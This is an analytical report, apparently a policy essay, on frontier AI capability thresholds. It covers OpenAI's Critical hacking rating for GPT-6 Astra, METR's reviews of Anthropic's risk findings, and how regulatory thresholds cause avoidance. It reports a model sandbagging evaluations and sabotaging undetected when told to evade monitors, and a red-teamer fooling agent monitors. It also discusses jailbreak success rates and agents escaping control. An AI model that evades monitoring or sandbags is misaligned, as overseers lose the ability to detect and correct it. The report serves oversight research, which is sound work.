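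OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

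Outside testing gave more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra had a 39 percent success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from Sol's 17 percent, but that neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The system card adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into two hardened products, but the framework refers to "many" hardened critical systems and gives no number. Informed people could disagree about whether these results show that Astra had crossed the threshold.

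### What the Critical rating required

Astra's Critical rating meant OpenAI needed safeguards during development, not only before release. The main danger at that stage was that the model might attack something without being asked. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them, and monitored all work in which Astra used software tools. The monitors could alert staff, who could stop the work. New versions had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and employees could at first use them only in a restricted setting.

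The Critical rating does not account for all of the delays. OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks because of the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added filters and monitoring of customers' sessions, and limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

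This figure shows how far AI safeguards are from the reliability bands in IEC 61508. Unlike a shut-off valve, AI safeguards also face opponents who learn from each failure. If every such prompt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker with 10 prompts would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI also blocks responses and bans accounts, so the chance of a successful attack is lower. But no one has published a number for how low it has to be at either level.

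The monitoring also has a weakness. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI also found that Astra respected security restrictions more often than Sol did, so Astra may be less inclined to cause harm even though it is better at hiding it. A safety argument for a Critical model has to weigh these two findings against each other. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company published a summary of its internal Safeguards Report.

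### What the UK AI Security Institute found

On 1 December, almost three months after the release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test relevant to the second route to the Critical level. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November and also rated it Critical.

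AISI's earlier networks contained a weakness that the designers had put there for models to find. Zero Energy did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI and a security company spent five months building it, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results were:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
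|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both facts weaken the evidence that the models could do the same to a well-run company. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. That was the right way to check the rating, but it means AISI confirmed the trigger without testing the safety argument, so its results do not show whether OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient for release.

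### How many levels are worth having?

The best argument for a ladder is that it lets developers match controls to the severity of each danger. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for AI self-improvement, so it could concentrate its strictest controls on hacking. If the framework had stopped at High, no rule would have required OpenAI to secure Astra during development. A single threshold could also have required this, but only if OpenAI had applied the same controls to every High model since February.

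A second benefit is that a company can prepare for a level before reaching it. OpenAI has started to do this for biology. It is developing four scenarios in which an expert uses a model to create a new biological or chemical threat, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to discuss the dangers and ways to measure them. But defining a level early does not ensure that a company prepares for it. OpenAI had a Critical level for hacking from 2023 onwards, yet it introduced many of the necessary controls only after the Hugging Face incident and the first results from Astra.

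Each extra level also needs its own tests, which can give a false impression of precision. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology requires a model to predict how mutations change the behavior of a human protein. OpenAI provisionally set the cut-off at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. This gap is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI acknowledges that the cut-off was difficult to set, and predicting how mutations affect a harmless protein is only a substitute for designing a dangerous one. A 25-tonne limit for chlorine is also arbitrary, but it is clear what it measures.

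Tests also become less useful once every new model gets full marks, because they can no longer show how far a model is above one level or how close it is to the next. By September, OpenAI had retired its two main tests for High hacking ability because models were scoring near the maximum. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer".

The most serious difficulty is that capabilities can jump a tier between tests. Sol never got through Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. A chemical company can see that its next delivery will take it into the upper tier, but an AI developer may find out only after it has trained the model, when any duty that applies during development is already late. Adding tiers does not solve this, because if tests cannot reliably tell neighboring tiers apart, a model may be two tiers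 higher than its developer thinks.

A developer can apply a stricter level's safeguards as soon as it cannot rule that level out, as OpenAI did in August. This works with two or three widely spaced levels. With many narrow levels, uncertain results would often leave several possible, and the developer would repeatedly have to apply the strictest one's safeguards.

The problem of blank upper levels also persists. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI now wants all leading developers to stop at successive thresholds until they can show that their safeguards are adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said exactly where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.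 Perplexity is easy to calculate, which makes it more like a tonnage than most capability tests are. But two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in hacking ability, particularly if one has had much more reinforcement learning.

A developer can set requirements for an upper tier before it knows which safeguards will work there. It can state which attackers the safety case must cover, how much risk may remain, and how independent the reviewer must be. IEC 61508 similarly sets a target failure rate and leaves the design to engineers. Anthropic could have set such requirements for ASL-4 in 2023 and later revised the safeguards without abandoning the tier.

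## Who checks a finding that a model is below the threshold?

Usually nobody outside the developer checks a finding that a model is below a threshold. The finding is itself a claim about safety, but once the developer has made it, it doesn't have to produce any further document in which a reviewer might notice a mistake. If the finding is wrong, the developer may learn this only after the model has done harm.

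METR examined several of Anthropic's 2026 findings on automated AI research and published its opinion, giving an unusually detailed example of what an outside check can add.

### Opus 4.6 and the sabotage risk report

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it did not have to write an affirmative case. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 along with the finding.

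A sabotage risk report assesses whether a model might act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote a pilot report in 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, and it reviewed both the original and the revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

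Anthropic could not be sure whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so it sensibly wrote much of the argument that crossing it would have required. It had done something similar for weapons in May 2025, when it applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But Anthropic had promised the sabotage reports at a product launch, whereas its policy required the affirmative case. Two weeks after the finding on Opus 4.6, version 3.0 of the policy removed both AI R&D-4 and the duty attached to it.

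### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Such surveys are unreliable even when the answers are counted correctly. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, although they had taken 19 percent longer. METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked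 the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Later results from its own tests, and the lack of public accounts of Opus 4.6 automating a key field, changed its mind. That lack of accounts becomes evidence only after a release, so it could not have justified the release. In its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged the support for the conclusion inadequate.

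METR assessed both whether the report's conclusion was true and whether the evidence supported it. A reviewer who assessed only the first would have passed the report. The second matters more for the next model, because a company that gets the right answer from a poor method may get the wrong one when a model is closer to the threshold.

### "Less than two" in August

The margin was much smaller by the summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July. By then the test for automated research was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

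The unredacted version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

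METR published its review of this finding on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, meant to come before the danger. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July.

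Anthropic's public statement was therefore probably true. But "less than two" covers both 1.2 and 1.97, which a reader would respond to very differently. METR needed the unredacted report to find the problem, but not a new test.

Testing was also becoming less useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detected capability gains. The August report covered an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than the best released one. Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before deployment.

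A reviewer also has to check the wording of the threshold, because a company can change it shortly before measuring the model. Anthropic amended its definition of automated research on 8 July, a week before the date to which the finding applied. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain attackers and now covers models that could replace scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic acknowledged its models might give relevant attackers significant help but found that they did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for both changes.

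### What METR could see

METR reviewed the August finding as part of a larger investigation, published the same day as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and that these staff held about 15 interviews. It also reports that Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

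METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on each stage of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and a forecast for a future model. It worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected.

METR's main measurement was the trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the trend is 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimates were:

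| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier trend | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
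| The same growth with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80 percent, as a subjective guess |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark trend therefore can't show whether Anthropic was above or below two. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish.

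The result also depends on the comparison period. METR compared the recent pace with that of the previous year and a half, whereas Anthropic's policy compares it partly with the fastest pace the company sustained without significant help from AI. Anthropic made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger, so a factor of two by METR's measure might be less than two under the policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nonetheless read METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

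Outsiders could not have reproduced this check using only released models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public scores could reflect a single jump in early 2026 followed by progress at the old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

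The public still has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR could state its main findings freely and disclose where Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors speed up. That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its pace would help others do the same, but it also means that outside checks will be hardest to verify for the most important findings.

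### Why faster researchers do not settle the question

Staff surveys measure something different, though they seem to offer a simpler test. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was of similar quality, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagreed.

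Cotra shows how such figures relate to the pace of progress. Her reasoning can be applied to the earlier example, in which computation and algorithms each improve by a factor of 3 in a normal year:

1. Progress doubles if effective computation grows by a factor of 81 in a year. If raw computation still grows by a factor of 3, algorithms must improve by a factor of 27, which would normally take three years.
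2. Researchers need computation for experiments as well as their own labor. In a simple economic model that gives both equal weight, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor.
3. If computation for experiments grows no faster than before, making discoveries three times as fast takes 3² = 9 times as much labor.

Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times. She then raises it to about 10, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. In the same simple model, doubling the researchers' labor would make discovery only about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 21 percent faster.

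Employees could therefore feel many times more productive while the company remained below the threshold. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the pace of discovery rose with labor to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the required increase in labor would fall from 9 times to about 5 times.

The employees' estimates are also uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought this very unlikely. A developer that wants to show it is below the threshold needs direct evidence on the pace of progress, and most of that evidence is confidential.

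### The determination in the share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares that autumn and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus and the documents around them:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
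- **9 November:** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing the new model's tests and risks, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- **10 November:** In the next version of the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

The last two statements can both be true because the policy has two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to that. The second is an expected doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic based its determination on the second, so it did not need to find that any current model had crossed the threshold.

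Acting on a forecast is reasonable here because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, and a company that waited for a clear trend would recognize the acceleration late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. METR said redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

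The determination triggered the planned measures in Anthropic's policy but did not require the company to pause or make a strong argument. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

No public authority had to agree. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Securities law does make a company liable for materially misleading statements to investors, which may explain why the prospectus changed faster than the safety documents. But the law protects people who buy shares. It provides no such check on a developer that is not raising money from the public, and it does not require a model's risk to be acceptable.

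### When Anthropic must get an outside review

The August finding also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's rule on outside review. The rule requires a review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the automated research threshold. If Anthropic finds that none of its models has crossed that threshold, the rule doesn't require outside review of that finding.

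The November determination does not clearly solve this. Anthropic has met the threshold as a company but does not think its newest model has, so it is unclear whether a report on Mythos 5.2 would count as covering a highly capable model.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any Risk Report, including one that finds every model below the threshold. The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not yet requested one. METR has reviewed both of Anthropic's Risk Reports at least in part, which is more outside review than Anthropic's policy requires. But a developer can stop seeking voluntary reviews when it expects an unfavorable result.

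### Findings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews its capability findings, including the one that placed GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing if the company judges that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. METR (2025) evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed its risks before its release, and METR (2026) later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave OpenAI an independent opinion on these two models, but OpenAI decided when to ask for one.

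Google DeepMind publishes findings that distinguish approaching a threshold from crossing it. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reported that the model had passed an alert level for hacking but had not reached the critical capability level. Readers can therefore see that the model was getting close, which a simple "not crossed" would not show. But the company itself set both levels and decided where the model stood.

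METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents used internally by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape the companies' control. Except where METR noted otherwise, redactions did not remove information important to its conclusions. The report is a useful check on the danger itself, but it does not establish whether each company applied its own thresholds correctly. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but there appears to be no published equivalent for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

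### The European rebuttal procedure

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer bears the burden of proof once a model crosses the compute threshold and the presumption of systemic risk applies. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

The developer can include arguments that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. A model trained with a great deal of computation for one narrow purpose might qualify. The Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, and the model then remains subject to the stricter duties. Under the company policies, by contrast, a weak argument that a model is below the threshold can succeed if the company's leaders accept it.

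This procedure covers only models above the compute threshold. A developer whose model is below it does not have to file anything, and usually counts the operations itself. The Commission can still designate such a model, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, but somebody first has to suspect that the model is dangerous, which would be difficult if the company used it only internally.

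The Act at least gives the decision to someone other than the developer, but the procedure also needs officials who can judge whether an argument is good enough. Because some harmless models exceed a compute threshold, a cautious office could burden their developers for no benefit, while an overworked one could accept arguments too readily.

### How nuclear operators screen their own changes

American nuclear power plants make far too many changes for a regulator to approve each one in advance. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator decides whether a change needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule has been in use for decades and works roughly as follows:

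1. The operator checks whether the proposed change affects the plant as described in its safety analysis, which the NRC has reviewed.
2. If the change could have an adverse effect, the operator works through eight criteria. These include whether it would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident, create the possibility of a different type of accident, or depart from an approved method of evaluation.
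3. If the change meets any of the criteria, or alters the technical specifications in the license, the operator must apply for a license amendment before going ahead.
4. If not, the operator can proceed, but must keep a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was needed. It sends the NRC summaries of these evaluations at least every two years, and inspectors examine a sample.

The operator therefore makes the below-threshold finding itself, as an AI developer does, but it must keep records and use criteria it cannot rewrite. An engineer who signs an evaluation knows that an inspector may read it later. The regulator can also compare similar decisions at different plants.

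The system can fail badly. When Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant, it concluded under the rule that the new design did not itself need an amendment. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year in use. Investigators found unexpected wear in many others, and the company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that inspectors had missed opportunities to question the company's evaluation. A full review beforehand might also have missed the fault, because it arose partly from a supplier's computer model that underestimated how fast steam and water would flow past the tubes.

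AI developers could copy the record-keeping more easily than the rest of the nuclear process. A nuclear operator compares each change with a safety analysis that the NRC has already reviewed, but nobody has approved a baseline analysis for an AI model. A new model may also differ from the last one in ways that its developer does not understand. A rule could still require developers to record the test results behind each below-threshold finding, the effort put into elicitation, the wording of the threshold at the time, and any dissent among staff. Inspectors could then examine the closest cases.

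### What better checks would cost

The easiest improvement is to publish an estimate and a range instead of a verdict. If Anthropic had written in August that its central estimate was just below two and that it might already have exceeded two, readers would have understood the finding much better without learning how the company trains its models. But competitors would learn roughly how fast the company was progressing, and investors or politicians might react to the figure without appreciating how uncertain it is.

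Anthropic could also stop limiting mandatory outside review to reports that cover a highly capable model. It could instead require a review whenever the company's estimate comes within a set margin of the threshold. With a margin of 20 percent, any estimate above 1.6 would have triggered a review, so the August finding would have qualified easily. Estimates further below the threshold would remain exempt. This rule would give companies a reason to report estimates just outside the margin, so a reviewer would occasionally have to check those as well.

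A light review is quick, but a reviewer who works only from a company's report can find weak inferences more easily than dangers the company left out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

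From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested its models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and nobody could have found the omission by reading the report more carefully. After discovering the gap, Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

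An evaluator inside the company has a better chance of finding such gaps. METR describes a researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry.

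This kind of review takes a lot of skilled work. METR's investigation took about 27 person-weeks for one hazard at one company. At that rate, reviewing four hazards at each of four companies would take about 440 person-weeks, or roughly nine person-years, per round. METR also published its review 16 weeks after the date to which the August finding applied. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously made in 32. If a review had to finish before the company could use a model, it would have to be much faster or it would delay the model considerably.

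AI reviewers are faster. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft section on misalignment, which took the model 24 minutes. It judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. But a model with misaligned goals might conceal what such a review is meant to find, so a company cannot rely on the review as an independent check.

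Confidential evidence needs a reviewer who won't pass it to competitors. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full METR report and related material from Anthropic. A specialist agency with secure facilities could examine such evidence routinely, as the NRC does with sensitive information about nuclear plants. The agency would have to pay enough to compete with developers for staff, and a leak could give other developers the methods that the redactions protect.

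## Do developers stay below thresholds to avoid the duty?

There is no clear evidence yet that AI developers train smaller models to stay below a threshold. But there is testimony from inside Anthropic that an expensive duty pressures a company to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold. Studies of French firms and American banks show both kinds of avoidance at other regulatory thresholds, and the two are easy to confuse.

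### Why it pays to stop just short

Economists call a threshold a notch when crossing it triggers a cost all at once. A firm that would otherwise end up just above the notch can avoid the whole cost by shrinking slightly, but a firm far above it would have to shrink too much to make that worthwhile. Firms therefore bunch just below the notch and leave a gap just above it.

An invented example shows which developers would stay below a threshold to avoid the duty. Each AI developer has an ideal model size, *a*, measured in training compute on a scale where one unit is a tenfold increase. A developer that trains a model of a different size, *x*, loses (a − x)²/2 in value, so a small departure from the ideal loses almost nothing. Any model above the threshold *T* also requires a safety argument, which costs *F*.

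A developer whose ideal size is above T can train that model and pay F, or stop at T and lose (a − T)²/2. Stopping is cheaper if:

*(a − T)²/2 < F, which means a < T + √(2F)*

If F is 0.02, the affected range is √0.04 = 0.2 orders of magnitude wide. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, every developer whose ideal model would take between 10²⁵ and about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP stops at 10²⁵, and those whose ideal model would take more cross the threshold.

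Now suppose a regulator splits the duty into four parts that cost 0.005 each, and attaches them to four thresholds spaced well apart. Each part affects a range √0.01 = 0.1 wide, or 0.4 in all. If the developers' ideal sizes are evenly spread, the two designs compare as follows:

| | One step of 0.02 | Four steps of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Total range in which developers stop short | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average reduction in size for those that stop | 0.1 | 0.05 |
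| Largest reduction | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total reduction (range × average) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total value lost by those that stop | 0.0013 | 0.0007 |

With four steps, twice as many developers stay just below a step, but each shrinks its model half as much on average. The total reduction in model size is the same, and the developers lose half as much value.

The width of the affected range is proportional to the square root of F, so even a light duty causes some bunching below the threshold. If F were 100 times smaller, the range would be only 10 times narrower.

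### How economists measure bunching

The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!* describes the usual method:

1. Find the window around the threshold in which firms are unusually common or unusually rare.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the firms outside the window and extend it across the window. The curve estimates how many firms of each size there would be without the rule.

If the curve predicts 40 firms just below the threshold and 38 just above, but the actual counts are 58 and 20, about 18 firms seem to have stayed below on purpose. This assumes that the counts would have followed a smooth curve without the rule. Researchers test this assumption by trying other windows and curves, and by looking for spikes where no rule applies.

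In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) used this method on Pakistani tax records. Pakistan taxed a person's entire income at a higher rate once it passed a cutoff. If, for example, the rate rose from 5 to 6 percent at 500,000 rupees, someone who earned 503,000 would take home less than someone who earned 500,000, so nobody should want to earn just above the cutoff.

Kleven and Waseem found large spikes in the number of taxpayers just below income tax cutoffs, but also many people in the ranges where earning less would have left them better off. About 90 percent of the wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed who would have gained by moving out of these ranges had not done so. Many seemed not to have understood the tax schedule or noticed the cutoffs. Kleven and Waseem estimated that bunching among wage earners would have been about 10 times larger without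 such obstacles. A spike can therefore be small even when the incentive to stay below a cutoff is strong. AI developers employ lawyers and are much less likely to overlook a threshold, though they may find it hard to change a training run at short notice.

### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labor rules begin at 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. Larger firms were also rarer than expected from the pattern among small firms.

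From these two facts, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the cost to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Some productive firms stayed small, and those that grew past 50 employees hired fewer people than they otherwise would have.

But the spike at 49 comes from tax returns, in which firms report their own size. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) uses payroll records instead, which firms have to file for every employee, with heavy fines for errors. The spike disappears completely in these records.

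Many firms had grown past the threshold without reporting it. The share that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 or 51 employees were especially likely to declare exactly 49.

A false number on the tax return carried little risk, because it did not affect the firm's taxes and labor inspectors used other definitions of size. The legal headcount was hard to calculate, so employees and unions often had only the declared figure to go by, and in practice the duty depended on that figure. The share of firms that had a works council, or tried to elect one, jumped from about 25 to 60 percent once the declared size passed 49.

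In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu find that the threshold may have had only limited effects on firms' performance and growth. They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the cost of the rules by assuming that firms obeyed them. Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold when they allow for some evasion, so the size of the cost remains in dispute. Whatever the cost, the payroll records show that a spike in self-reported figures does not prove that any firm stayed small.

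### Banks below $10 billion and $50 billion

American banks offer better evidence of avoidance. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests and limited their debit-card fees. Above $50 billion, banks also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to plan for their own failure.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found more banks than expected just below both thresholds. They found no such excess before the Act, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new rules began. They estimated that the cost of the rules was equivalent to a tax of 0.41 percent on annual profits at the first threshold and a further 0.11 percent at the second. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that is $4.16 million a year, enough to pay about 52 compliance officers. The excess shrank when Congress relaxed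 the rules in 2018.

At least some of these banks did limit their growth. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly.

Alvero and colleagues also found that banks usually estimated the cost of the rules to be much higher than their behavior implied. A regulator should therefore be careful with AI developers' estimates of what a safety argument would cost.

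In a simulation by Alvero and colleagues, medium-sized banks stayed small to avoid the strictest rules, which helped the largest banks gain market share even though they faced those rules. A threshold aimed at the leading AI developers could likewise hold back the companies closest to catching up with them.

In 2019, regulators replaced the single category above $50 billion with four categories and added a few requirements at each new threshold, a change similar to the one in the invented example. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) covers 2016 to 2023 and reports that bunching decreased at $50 billion but appeared at $100 billion and $250 billion, two of the new thresholds. As in the example, smaller steps moved the bunching to more places without ending it. Several banks still grew past the thresholds that applied to them.

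### Smaller models or lower scores

An AI developer can likewise respond by building a different model or by changing what it reports about the model it has. The first response may be what a regulator wants. A chemical company that stores 24 tonnes of chlorine instead of 30, to stay out of the upper tier of the Seveso directive, has less chlorine to release in an accident. A developer that trains a less dangerous model to avoid having to make a safety argument has also reduced the risk.

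A developer can reduce the number of operations counted toward a compute threshold without reducing the danger, by using more efficient algorithms or giving the model more computation when it runs.

With a capability threshold, developers are more likely to change what they report than to change the model. A developer chooses the amount of training compute in advance, but often discovers a dangerous ability only after paying for training. Weakening the model at that point could also remove abilities that customers would pay for, while testing it less thoroughly costs nothing.

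In the earlier example of a model with a true ability of 62 and a threshold of 60, testing that fell short by 5 points missed the crossing about 77 percent of the time. If the testers made less effort and fell short by 10 points, they would miss it about 98 percent of the time without falsifying any scores.

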